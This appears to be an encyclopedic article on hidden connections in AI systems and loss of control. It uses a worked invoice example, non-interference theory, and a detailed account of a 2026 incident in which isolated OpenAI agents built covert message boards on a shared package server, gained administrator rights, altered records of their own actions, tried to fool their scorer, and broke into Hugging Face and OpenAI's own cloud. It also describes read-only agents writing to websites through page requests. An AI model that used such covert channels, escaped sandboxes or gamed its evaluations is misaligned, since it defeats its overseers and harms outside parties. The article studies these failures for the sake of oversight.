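# Hidden connections in deployed AI systems: how they arise, why monitoring misses them, and whether they could lead to loss of control

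## What hidden connections and loss of control are

A hidden connection, or hidden coupling, is a path through which an AI system and a person, a program or another AI system affect each other, when the operator is unaware of at least one of the path, the party at the other end or the purpose. The operator is the organisation that runs the AI system and is answerable for what it does. The subject gained practical importance in 2026. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, recounts that AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests communicated across runs that the company had meant to keep separate.

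Much of the concern about hidden connections is that they might lead to loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system. Official bodies disagree about how long that state must last to count as loss of control. Either can occur without the other, since a company with hidden connections throughout its systems may still be able to switch everything off, and people could lose control of a system even if they know all its connections.

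### An example: four hundred invoices

Suppose a furniture wholesaler receives four hundred supplier invoices a day and uses AI agents to check them. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser or a shell (a program that takes typed commands), to act over many steps with little human direction. The Preliminary Report (2026) of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI similarly describes an agent as any computer system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals with the tools it has. The wholesaler is the operator, and its suppliers are external actors, meaning people, organisations or programs outside the operator's authority.

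Each invoice gets its own run, which is one agent's work on one task from start to finish. The agent opens the invoice, looks up the order, compares the prices and drafts a payment. Four hundred invoices take four hundred runs, all using the same underlying model. The wholesaler intends the runs to have no connection with one another, so each takes place in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the programs inside it from other systems. In OpenAI's tests, too, the agents had separate sandboxes and were meant to complete their tasks independently, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

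The agent couldn't do this job in a sandbox with no openings. It needs software to read a scanned page, and it fetches that software from a server. It also needs somewhere to leave the finished draft, so the wholesaler gives all the runs one folder. The server and the folder are shared services, meaning servers or stores that many runs use.

The wholesaler watches all this through standard monitoring, which means recording network, account and tool activity, with automatic alerts and human review of what they flag. For example, an alert goes off when a draft payment exceeds a set sum or a run contacts an unfamiliar address, and a clerk looks into it. The wholesaler may also keep each run's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. If a draft in the folder has changed overnight and nobody knows how, any of four hundred runs or a colleague could have changed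 it. The clerk then has a problem of attribution, which means establishing which system or actor caused an observed event.

### The control loop

Safety engineers can describe the wholesaler's position with an accident model that predates AI agents, Nancy Leveson's STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats a system as a structure of controls. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies it to systems that contain AI. The basic unit is a loop. A controller sends commands through an actuator to a process, and sensors send back feedback. The controller interprets the feedback using a process model, its working idea of the process's state and behavior, and then chooses the next command. The system is safe while the process stays within certain bounds, called safety constraints. When the process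 leaves those bounds, the controls have failed somewhere along the loop.

At the wholesaler, the accounts manager is the controller, and the runs and the payments they draft are the process. She acts on the process by setting permissions and by launching and stopping runs, and she gets feedback from logs and alerts. Her process model is four hundred separate runs, each of which reads one invoice and drafts one payment.

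Now suppose one run finds that the company's currency table is out of date. The agent saves a corrected table in the shared folder, where later runs find and use it. The new table contains an error, so sixty drafts go out with the wrong rate. In the manager's model the runs are independent, so she takes these for sixty separate mistakes by a careless agent, stops everything and starts again. The table is still in the folder, so the errors come back. Her feedback was accurate and her stop command worked, but she chose the wrong remedy because her model left out the path from run to run through the folder.

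Barrett and colleagues also stress that in such accidents, every AI component can operate exactly as its developers trained it to and the whole system can still end in a hazardous state. They point out that AI can be both a controller and part of a controlled process. The invoice agent is part of the process that the manager controls, and it controls a smaller process, the drafting of payments. The later runs took the corrected table into account, and only the people responsible for the system didn't know about it. Whether a connection is hidden depends on those people's understanding of the system.

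The loop is a limited guide to this subject because Barrett and colleagues worked out only its simplest form. They left for later research systems with several AI agents and systems with no single controller, where agents are most likely to affect one another unnoticed. Their framework, which has a companion hazard analysis method called STPA, shows where in the loop a hidden connection sits, but it does not yet explain how groups of agents form one.

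### Three ways of being hidden

The operator's picture of a system is whatever the people who set up, watch and stop it actually rely on, whether that is a diagram, an access list or a manager's memory. It can be thought of as a list that gives each connection's path, the party at the other end and the connection's purpose. A connection is hidden if its path is not on the list, or if the list omits or misstates the other party or the purpose.

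The currency table travelled by an unknown path, even though the manager knew about the folder it passed through. A path is defined by its two ends, and her list had a path from each run to the accounts department through the folder, but none from one run to another.

Sometimes a path is on the list, but someone other than the expected party is using it. The wholesaler lets suppliers ask an agent about late payments through a web form. A thief who has stolen a supplier's password uses the form to ask the same sort of questions. The form and its function haven't changed, but the wholesaler is wrong about who is using it. If outsiders use such a path to send instructions to compromised machines and get results back, they have a command channel.

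In other cases the operator knows the path and the party but has not recognised everything the connection is used for. For example, a real supplier sends a real invoice by the usual route, and the small print contains a sentence telling the agent to skip the price check. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, in which an agent reads material containing planted instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. The manager has listed the connection as "invoices, from this supplier, for billing", but it is now also a way to steer the agent.

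A complete inventory of machines, accounts and permitted routes would expose an unknown path, but it would not reveal an unknown party or purpose, because the path in those cases is already listed and looks correct.

### Non-interference: a test for whether two things affect each other

Whether a connection exists is a matter of cause and effect, and whether it is hidden depends on what the operator knows. Computer security has had a formal test for the first part of this definition for over forty years. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced a property called non-interference. SRI, the research institute whose Computer Science Laboratory developed the theory, explains that one security domain is non-interfering with another if nothing the first does can influence the outputs the second later receives.

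The formal version rests on a comparison between two histories. Let *w* be any sequence of commands that agents A and B give to a system. Let *w* − A be the same sequence with every command of A's struck out and B's left in their order. Let view_B(*w*) be everything that B observes in the course of *w*. Then A does not affect B if

view_B(*w*) = view_B(*w* − A), for every possible sequence *w*.

Proving that there is no effect requires showing that the two sides agree for all sequences, since a single sequence in which they differ proves an effect.

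In a simple example, two agents share a folder that starts empty. Each agent can save a file or list the files. The result depends on how the folder works.

| How the folder works | What the agents do | What B observes | What B observes with A's commands struck out | Does A affect B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents see all files | A saves a file, then B lists the folder | The file's name | An empty folder | Yes |
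| Each agent sees only its own files; the folder holds ten files in all | A saves ten files, then B tries to save one | "Folder full" | "Saved" | Yes |
| Each agent sees only its own files and may save five | Any sequence | Answers that depend on B's own commands alone | The same answers | No |

In the middle row, B cannot open A's files or even see their names, so an administrator who checked the access rights would find the agents properly separated. But A can still make B's attempt to save a file succeed or fail, and can use this to pass B a yes or a no. The last arrangement has no such connection, because what B sees in a listing depends only on what B has saved, and whether B may save another file depends only on how many B has already saved. Removing A's commands would change neither.

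Effects can run one way only. In the first arrangement, if B has permission to list files but not to save them, A affects B without B affecting A. A small convenience, such as a column in the listing that shows when each file was last opened, would create a path from B to A, because A could then tell that B has been looking.

This is why access rules alone do not rule out hidden connections. The lecture slides for Purdue University's *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* explain that the Bell–LaPadula model, a classic set of access rules for systems that hold secrets, describes mechanisms that block illegal flows of information but does not define what it means for no illegal flow to exist. A list of forbidden acts does not guarantee the absence of such flows either. The tutorial *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* contrasts security properties with ordinary safety properties, which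 typically require that a system not do some particular undesirable thing. In the folder example, no single act is undesirable. A saved some files, which it is allowed to do, and B received an error message, which happens every day. The effect appears only when someone compares the actual history with the one that would have occurred without A, and the operator's logs contain only the actual one.

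Goguen and Meseguer stated the test for deterministic machines, which always give the same response to the same commands. Language models usually do not, so for AI agents it makes sense to compare how often B makes each possible observation when A is present and when A is absent. The result also depends on what counts as an observation. The third folder passes if B sees only the answers, but fails if B can also time them and the disk is slower when A is busy.

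Two runs of the same model with the same instructions, A and B, may well choose the same file name in the same minute, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that they had communicated. If A's commands were removed, B would still choose that name, because the similarity comes from their shared model and instructions. In *Security Models and Information Flow*, McLean drew a similar distinction, arguing that a rival theory, nondeducibility, is really about the sharing of information and not its flow. He found the proper handling of causes in such models "very tricky" and concluded that it requires treating programs themselves as inputs to the system. For agents, that means counting the model and its instructions among the possible causes of what a run does.

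Strict non-interference is also rare in practice. Any two runs on one machine compete for processor time and so affect each other slightly. Under this definition, every large operator therefore has many hidden connections, nearly all of them trivial. This is a real drawback of such a broad definition. It establishes only that a path exists and that the operator is unaware of something about it. How much information the path can carry, and whether anyone or anything uses it, must be determined case by case.

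### Hard cases

A connection can be hidden even if it uses a documented feature and anyone can read the messages. For example, the wholesaler's software lets agents attach comments to a draft payment, and the manager has read the manual that explains how. Two runs begin to use the comments to tell each other which price checks the clerk tends to skip. The manager acts on a picture of the system in which comments explain drafts to the clerk. The connection is hidden because that picture doesn't include the runs' use of the comments.

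A connection is harder to classify when only one engineer knows about it. Suppose an engineer discovers that runs can read each other's drafts, thinks it harmless and tells nobody. The operator is an organisation, and it may not count as knowing everything its employees know. The control loop suggests that the operator knows about a connection only if the knowledge reaches the people who set permissions, read alerts and decide when to stop the system. The connection is therefore not hidden if the engineer is one of those people and takes it into account in that work, but it is hidden if he works in another department, however well he understands it. On this reading, a connection can also become hidden without any technical change, for instance when the only person who knew of it leaves the company. Someone might object that large organisations would then have hidden connections everywhere,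 since most technical facts are known to a few people at most, but that is probably true.

An interface that is known but unmonitored is not a hidden connection. Suppose the manager's list of interfaces correctly records that runs can query a supplier's price list, whose price list it is and what it is for, but she has decided that recording the queries costs too much. She lacks feedback, which is a different weakness in the loop from a faulty model, and she knows what she isn't monitoring. But if someone else takes over the supplier's server, or an agent starts using the queries for something else, her list of interfaces becomes wrong and she gets no signal to correct it.

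An ordinary software fault is usually not a hidden connection. An agent that misreads a seven as a one and drafts the wrong payment has made an error, but the error doesn't open a path between the agent and anything else. A fault creates a hidden connection when it lets one thing affect another without anyone knowing. For example, a mistake in the folder's permissions might let one run overwrite another run's draft, and the path between the two runs is hidden until somebody discovers it. The definition doesn't require that the agents, their developers or any outsider intended the connection. This is useful because motive is often the hardest thing for an investigation to establish.

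### What counts as loss of control

Three definitions of loss of control have some official standing; the first two are given here as quoted by Barrett and colleagues. The International AI Safety Report, in its 2025 wording, describes a scenario in which general-purpose AI systems run "outside of anyone's control" and people have no clear way to regain it. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which accompanies the AI Act, refers to risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in its September 2026 brief, means a situation in which "humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system", according to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the International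 AI Safety Report, chaired one of the working groups for the EU code and co-chairs the UN Panel, so the differences between the definitions are unlikely to reflect rival schools of thought.

The definitions differ most on whether loss of control must be permanent. The International AI Safety Report's wording excludes any case in which people later regained control, because a way to regain it evidently existed. The EU and UN wordings have no such condition, so they would cover an hour in which nobody could reliably stop a system.

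The International AI Safety Report's definition covers only systems outside "anyone's" control, so it does not apply if a thief takes over the wholesaler's agents, because the thief then controls them. The other two definitions refer to "humans" in general, and the thief is human, so on a literal reading they do not apply either. This is a particular problem for hidden connections, because an outsider gaining a command channel is one of the clearest ways for an operator to lose the ability to direct its own system. In such cases, it seems better to specify who has lost control.

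The EU definition concerns a model, while the UN definition concerns a system. In the wholesaler's office, the faulty currency table was in the folder, not in the model, so it would have kept causing errors after a change of model. A definition limited to the model can miss such leftovers. The Code also lists possible sources of the risk, including misalignment with human intent, self-replication, deception and power-seeking behaviour. All of these are properties of a model or its behaviour. The list, which is not presented as complete, does not include gaps in the operator's knowledge of the system.

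The choice of definition affects how many events count as loss of control. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hindustan Times reported that November that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had spoken of "significant loss of control events" and said that OpenAI had lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure. The same article describes loss-of-control incidents broadly, as cases where a system acts outside its intended rules, goals or oversight in ways that make it hard to stop, steer or reverse. It also cites a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British institute, of 11.3 reported incidents a day in the thirty days to 7 August. The International AI Safety Report's definition is too narrow to produce a count that high, so readers need to know which sense a headline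 uses before they can draw conclusions from it.

The Panel's position is more guarded than some of the coverage. Bengio said that three things researchers had long warned about had now come together outside the laboratory: agents with a goal that conflicts with what people intend, enough ability to act on it, and surroundings that leave them free to do so. But the Panel did not predict severe loss of control, nor did it take the uncertainty as a sign that such systems would stay controllable. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the Panel treated the breach mainly as a failure of model alignment when it was a failure of corporate oversight, and that talk of "loss of control" draws attention away from established forms of liability. The press release is less open to this criticism than one might expect, since it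 names neglected cybersecurity practice as the immediate lesson before turning to training methods as the graver worry. The paper's point about emphasis still holds, because "loss of control" describes what people can no longer do and, like "hidden connection", leaves open who is at fault.

### Why neither implies the other

Many hidden connections do not reduce the operator's control. In the second folder arrangement, the operator does not know that agent A can make agent B's attempt to save a file fail, but can still direct both agents, restrict them and shut them down. No definition of loss of control would include this case, so a hidden connection is not sufficient for loss of control.

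The Hugging Face case is more serious but leads to much the same conclusion. The agents reached outside networks without any person's knowledge or approval, but their weights, the numbers that make up the model, kept running on OpenAI's own computers, as Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out. OpenAI could therefore end the activity once it knew of it. However, the intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July, according to the Hindustan Times. A stop command on 12 July would presumably have worked, but OpenAI was not in a position to give one. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, leans towards treating this as a lack of control, because people cannot contain or control what they cannot see. On that view, a hidden connection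 through which agents do something consequential amounts to a temporary loss of control over that activity, though it still falls well short of a system that no one can bring back under control.

Loss of control can also happen when nothing is hidden. Barrett and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. They also describe a slow form, in which society becomes so dependent on AI systems that it can no longer do without them. In that case, the path and purpose of every connection could be on record, and people would still be unable to act on what they knew. Speed can also prevent people from acting. If a system completes an irreversible transaction in a second and a person needs a minute to object, the person can't prevent it, even if they see everything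 the system does.

Hidden connections and loss of control can still occur together, as in a hypothetical case from Eurasia Review's October 2026 op-ed *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. The operator of a military logistics system finds that the system's data are unreliable and withdraws its authority to redirect shipments. The main interface confirms the order, but a second agent, to which the first had delegated part of the work, keeps issuing changes through a separate service until the deadline for safe cancellation has passed. By the op-ed's proposed standard for defence operations, control has failed as soon as accountable people cannot prevent, interrupt or contain consequential actions outside the system's authorised scope within the time the mission allows, regardless of what the machine intended. If the operator knew about the second agent and the separate service, this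 is a loss of control with nothing hidden, and the remedy is a stop order that works on both. If the operator did not know, the confirmation is misleading because it covers only the main interface, and the operator has no reason to try anything else before the deadline.

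## How isolated agents came to communicate through a shared server

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart used a software package server as a message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026, gives the fullest account of how this began. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, gives an outside view of what the agents did in one week of July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

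### A server that many runs used

OpenAI gave each run its own sandbox, with a shell, Python, a browser and a way to install software. It controlled network access separately. Some runs had no internet access, and others could read web pages through a central cache.

Even a run without internet access might need a software package. OpenAI therefore kept its own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog program that fetches packages from outside, stores them and supplies them on request. Like the wholesaler's folder, Artifactory was a shared service, and many runs logged in to it with the same credential by design.

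Artifactory doesn't separate its users' activity, as Wijk and colleagues explain, so an agent that looked around the server could see what other agents had fetched. By Goguen and Meseguer's test, the runs were therefore connected before any agent wrote a message. OpenAI knew that its runs shared the server, but says it didn't expect the agents to communicate through it.

### From a stray file to a message board

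In training, a model attempts tasks and receives a score, called a reward, and the behaviour that earned the reward becomes more likely in future. OpenAI began a training run for an experimental model on 7 May, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison compiled the timeline from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference.

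On 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive. It could not open them because it had no internet access, though OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a way to get the documents and tried to make Artifactory, one of its few tools, fetch them. The attempt failed, but it incidentally left a file on the server. A table of events in OpenAI's report dates the earliest known file of this kind to 20 April, so this one was probably not the first, and neither was addressed to anyone.

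Four days later another agent needed a protein database file that it could not access. It guessed that an agent in some other environment might have the file, and that a note on Artifactory might reach that agent. It wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

On 13 May, other agents probing the server found notes of this kind and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. Agents didn't have to break in to use it, because the shared credential that OpenAI had issued for fetching packages also let them leave files and read each other's. A place that many runs could read from and write to was enough for agents to start communicating, once a few unsolvable tasks had given them a reason to search it.

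The board soon helped agents do things their permissions did not allow. By 26 May some had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, relying partly on information from the board. On 26 June one of the agents taking a cybersecurity test gained administrator rights over the server, and another used them to create a lasting account. For the next eight days agents could run their own commands on Artifactory, and they posted commands, results and credentials for others to use.

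Late on 4 July the volume of the agents' activity brought the server down. OpenAI took the server offline the next day. By 6 July OpenAI had started a fresh copy with none of the old messages, withdrawn the shared credential from new runs and blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

### The second board

Agents were communicating through the new copy by 8 July. They had found that they could create folders in the server's cache and write messages in the folder names. This required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages, according to Wijk and colleagues, so the second board did not depend on a break-in either. OpenAI had removed one way of writing to the server, but a run could still add entries to a listing that other runs could read.

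The agent that opened the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had to attack a program using one particular bug, and it had concluded that this was impossible because the program throws away whatever the bug produces. For about seven hours it had been creating test folders on the server to see whether they could help. It noticed that other agents were using the same server and reasoned that some might have similar tasks. At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, it created a folder whose name asked for ideas about a bug with "no consumer".

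Other agents replied quickly, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. When one agent found the board, it wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". PHASEONE10841 apparently did not realise that it had prompted the messages, because it took them as a sign that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment.

Some agents had opened a smaller board elsewhere on the same server about five hours earlier, using a different method, and PHASEONE10841 did not know about it. Because two groups of agents found a way to communicate within hours of each other, it is hard to attribute the board to one agent's lucky idea.

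The first board may also have helped the second one form. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had built to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. Willison dates the start of its training to 11 June, when the first board was active, and OpenAI confirms that the model trained during that period. The new server held none of the old messages, so any influence from the first board must have reached the agents through training.

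### Why the board grew

The July agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. In each task, the agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent got in.

Some of these tasks have no solution. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved, despite many attempts. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If both percentages count distinct tasks, agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

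The unsolved tasks are not necessarily the impossible ones, though. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved using the intended flaw, which is more than the share that no model has solved. The estimate may be too high, or models may have obtained some flags by other routes and received credit for them, since OpenAI's scorer, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, did not check which route an agent had taken.

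Agents also used the board more often when OpenAI allowed them to do more reasoning. It gave some agents far larger reasoning allowances than its commercial products have, to measure the most that its models could do. Agents stuck on hard tasks also tend to run longer, because an agent stops once it solves its task, but this probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, since OpenAI chose the allowances itself.

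OpenAI attributes the agents' turn to one another to what its models had learned in training; impossible tasks and long runs do not explain it. OpenAI trains its models to split work among several agents and to exchange information through a tool provided for the purpose. It believes the models carried this habit over to situations where the tool was switched off. In some training runs, an agent left notes in shared infrastructure as a memory aid or to test a system. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not alone and began to cooperate, and training then reinforced the behaviour.

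Training had also rewarded agents for using access they were not meant to have. One agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not see. It found a way into the environment that held the original, copied the answer and received a positive reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp through an interface that had no way to set one. It discovered that its browser had far greater privileges than intended and used them to change the time. OpenAI calls it reward hacking when a model finds an unintended way to earn the reward without doing the task as designed.

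OpenAI later reviewed the chains of thought from one training run that fed into the research model and found that agents probed out-of-bounds infrastructure more as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but its more serious forms, such as passing on data that the other agent was not meant to have, rose sharply.

This evidence fits OpenAI's explanation but doesn't prove it, because two things that rise during training may have a common cause. OpenAI could settle the question by training a similar model without the collaboration tool and checking whether it still leaves notes for others, but it reports no such experiment. The explanation does account for why OpenAI's models rarely gave up on impossible tasks. The impossibility of the tasks alone doesn't explain this, since the agents could simply have stopped trying.

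### How the agents divided the work

Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents that took part in the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They attribute roughly 95% of these agents to the research model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, so those on the board were a small minority. The following breakdown of the board's traffic from 7 to 13 July comes from software that sorted it by wording.

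| Kind of message | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as claiming a job or calling a halt | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

The agents' main project grew out of a misunderstanding. They quickly worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them the answer to every task. This took under four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and took it to mean that a scorer would read the record of each run and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They spent the following days trying to fool this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, and as far as the investigators can tell,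 the agents could have handed in their flags and passed.

About ten hours after the main board opened, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger allowance. The investigators withheld part of its name and call it PHASEONE[big]. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and handed over the research. PHASEONE[big] decided to delegate, and while active it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents.

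It divided the problem into several lines of work. In the first, some agents built easier versions of the programs they were supposed to attack, to try to get them swapped in for the real ones. The second dealt with the scorer, and the third with the records of the agents' own actions, which some agents managed to alter on a small scale.

Some of this work required a group, because an agent's run ends when it submits an answer, so it normally can't learn how the scorer works. The board let an agent that was nearly out of allowance set up a program that would report to the others after its run ended. Other agents volunteered to disable the program they had to attack, to find out whether an easier copy would replace it, though this would almost certainly make them fail. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little left to lose and sometimes pressed them hard. One volunteer received permission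 to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath".

The agents also developed rules for working together. They claimed ownership of shared files and used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from interfering. In one case, a file that a team depended on disappeared while the file's owner was silent. Another agent looked up what the team had done in an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and uploaded a backup when no one objected. The owner thanked it on returning. But the rules often failed. One agent allowed about forty seconds for vetoes to a risky plan and went ahead when none came. On 13 July, after one agent had posted under another's name by mistake, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages.

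The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period studied, and Wijk and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The records were far too long for people to read, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues warn that those agents may have made the organisation on the board look more impressive than it was. The message counts are more reliable than the accounts of what particular agents were trying to do.

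### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents turned to Hugging Face as a possible source of clues. On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841 identified a restricted dataset there that contained another AI model's attempts at a similar test, and asked on the board whether anyone had a login. The next day, an agent known as 38148c found Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them there. OpenAI counts 14 of these credentials, all with permission to change the accounts' content.

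Early on 11 July the same agent uploaded a dataset that caused Hugging Face's server to reveal internal files, including credentials for its live systems. A second agent did the same and posted its method. Hundreds of agents then stopped what they were doing and joined in. At about 16:00 UTC another agent got a Hugging Face machine to run commands of the agent's choosing. That agent became one of the attack's coordinators and assigned others to separate "lanes".

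Within 13 hours of that point, the agents had gained administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's clusters, which are groups of machines managed as one. They ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They obtained credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed the change as a draft, but the change never became part of the product.

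The agents used a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site to direct the machines they had taken over. The machines fetched instructions from the dataset and left their results there. Hugging Face knew this path well, because its site is for publishing and fetching datasets, but the path's use as a command channel was hidden.

The agents also took over a testing application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a relay. They stored stolen material in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name. Neither company's underlying systems appear to have been breached.

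About 700 agents joined the attack in all. Of 533 agents that had already been active on the board for some hours, over 90% took part, though some perhaps only briefly. Many recognised in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task. One explained why it carried on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Ethical concerns occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent refused to join. Another, which had found a working email account, asked on the board for permission to email the owner of a restricted dataset. A fellow agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the agent that had asked complied. Agents could therefore use the board to restrain one another as well as to recruit, but the investigators found few cases of restraint.

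The attack lost most of its force early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended those runs but don't know which one. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Damage inside OpenAI

The agents also attacked the company that was testing them. On 13 July they regained administrator rights over the package server through a newly discovered flaw.

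On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left in the server's cache, including what they needed to issue themselves administrator credentials. They used it to take control of the server again and then entered a cluster in OpenAI's cloud. That day, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI treats this activity as separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face, and it reports no effect on customers' data or on its products.

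The later agents ran on a different model in a different run, and they did not have to exchange messages with the earlier ones. The leftover material connected the two groups, as the currency table connected the wholesaler's runs.

### What the agents were after

The two reports give different reasons for the attack. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most of them were mainly trying to understand the scorer so that they could trick it.

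The investigators drew their evidence from the chains of thought of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer or its code, and 89 in finding a solution or the records of other agents' attempts. An AI model asked to choose one main motive for each agent classified about 60% as seeking to understand or reach the scorer and about 30% as seeking solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely, and they acknowledge that the two motives are often hard to tell apart.

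The circumstances still favour their reading. Many of the agents were confident that their tasks could not be done, so they had no reason to look for solutions to steal. They also believed that they already had the flags. They still needed a way to make a flag look honestly earned, and the records of other runs might show how the scorer judged that. OpenAI's account fits the earlier stages better. In May, agents were looking for missing files, and on 8 July some asked the board for public material about the tests.

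The difference affects how to prevent a repeat. If agents attack to get answers, an operator can do much to prevent attacks by keeping the answers out of reach. That would not have stopped agents that were trying to find out how OpenAI would grade their work. Removing the impossible tasks would probably have helped in either case.

### Where the two investigations part

Most other differences between the reports come from their different scopes. OpenAI's report covers April to late July and describes the causes in training, the security failures, the damage and the planned repairs. Wijk and colleagues answered seven questions that they had agreed with OpenAI, about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their data date from 7 July or later. Their remit did not include how the behaviour arose in training, the safeguards or the later damage to OpenAI's own systems.

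That helps to explain a difference in emphasis. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news article on the report, says the company judged the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. The independent investigators say much more about the group of agents, and about those that gave up their own chances to help it. They could not examine whether such a combination is rare, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded any wider pattern of similar incidents.

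OpenAI dates the first message on the new board to 16:01 UTC on 8 July, but Wijk and colleagues date the first message on the main board to about 23:00. The gap matches the seven hours that PHASEONE10841 spent creating test folders before it wrote to anyone, so OpenAI may be counting from the first test folder and Wijk and colleagues from the first request for help.

Neither report is a full check on the other. The investigators took no payment for their six days at OpenAI, though they accepted free use of its models. OpenAI supplied the material they worked from, about 1,300 records of individual runs and a copy of the board's contents, and could remove non-public information before publication. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages and found the likely sender of 99 among those records, which is good evidence that they saw nearly everything on the main board. They had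 not seen OpenAI's report when they published, and confirming its claims was not part of their task. The evidence about the events of May and June, and about the role of training, is OpenAI's own.

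## How limited web access and closed tests reached live systems

OpenAI owned the package server that its agents turned into a message board. In other cases from 2026, agents reached websites and accounts that belonged to strangers, despite boundaries that should have kept them out or limited what they could do there. These connections were hidden because the operators relied on boundaries that did not hold.

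### Agents that could only read

In May and June 2026, AI agents left about 18,000 posts on DSE wiki, a German-language site for programmers that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues recovered most of the posts from the wiki's edit history (*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, 2026). The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and OpenAI later confirmed this. Von Arx and colleagues believe that OpenAI had given the agents a timed exercise in looking up facts on the web, in which they could read pages but not write to them.

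Reading and writing are hard to separate on the web because a reader has to send a request to get a page. The request contains the page's address, which is a line of text that the reader can compose freely. The server usually records the address, along with the time and the sender, even if the page doesn't exist, so a reader can leave text on the server just by requesting a page.

Browsers label each request as a read or a write, and by convention a website changes nothing in response to a read. An operator can use these labels to allow reads and block writes. But the effect of a request depends on the website's software, which the operator doesn't control, and some old software makes changes in response to requests labelled as reads. Reuters reported that the agents exploited quirks of this kind in older wikis and other sites.

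The furniture wholesaler could have the same problem. Suppose its invoice agents are allowed to open web pages but not submit forms, and one supplier's old website has an ordinary link that confirms an order. If an agent follows that link while checking a price, the supplier ships forty chairs and the wholesaler's logs record the order as a page view.

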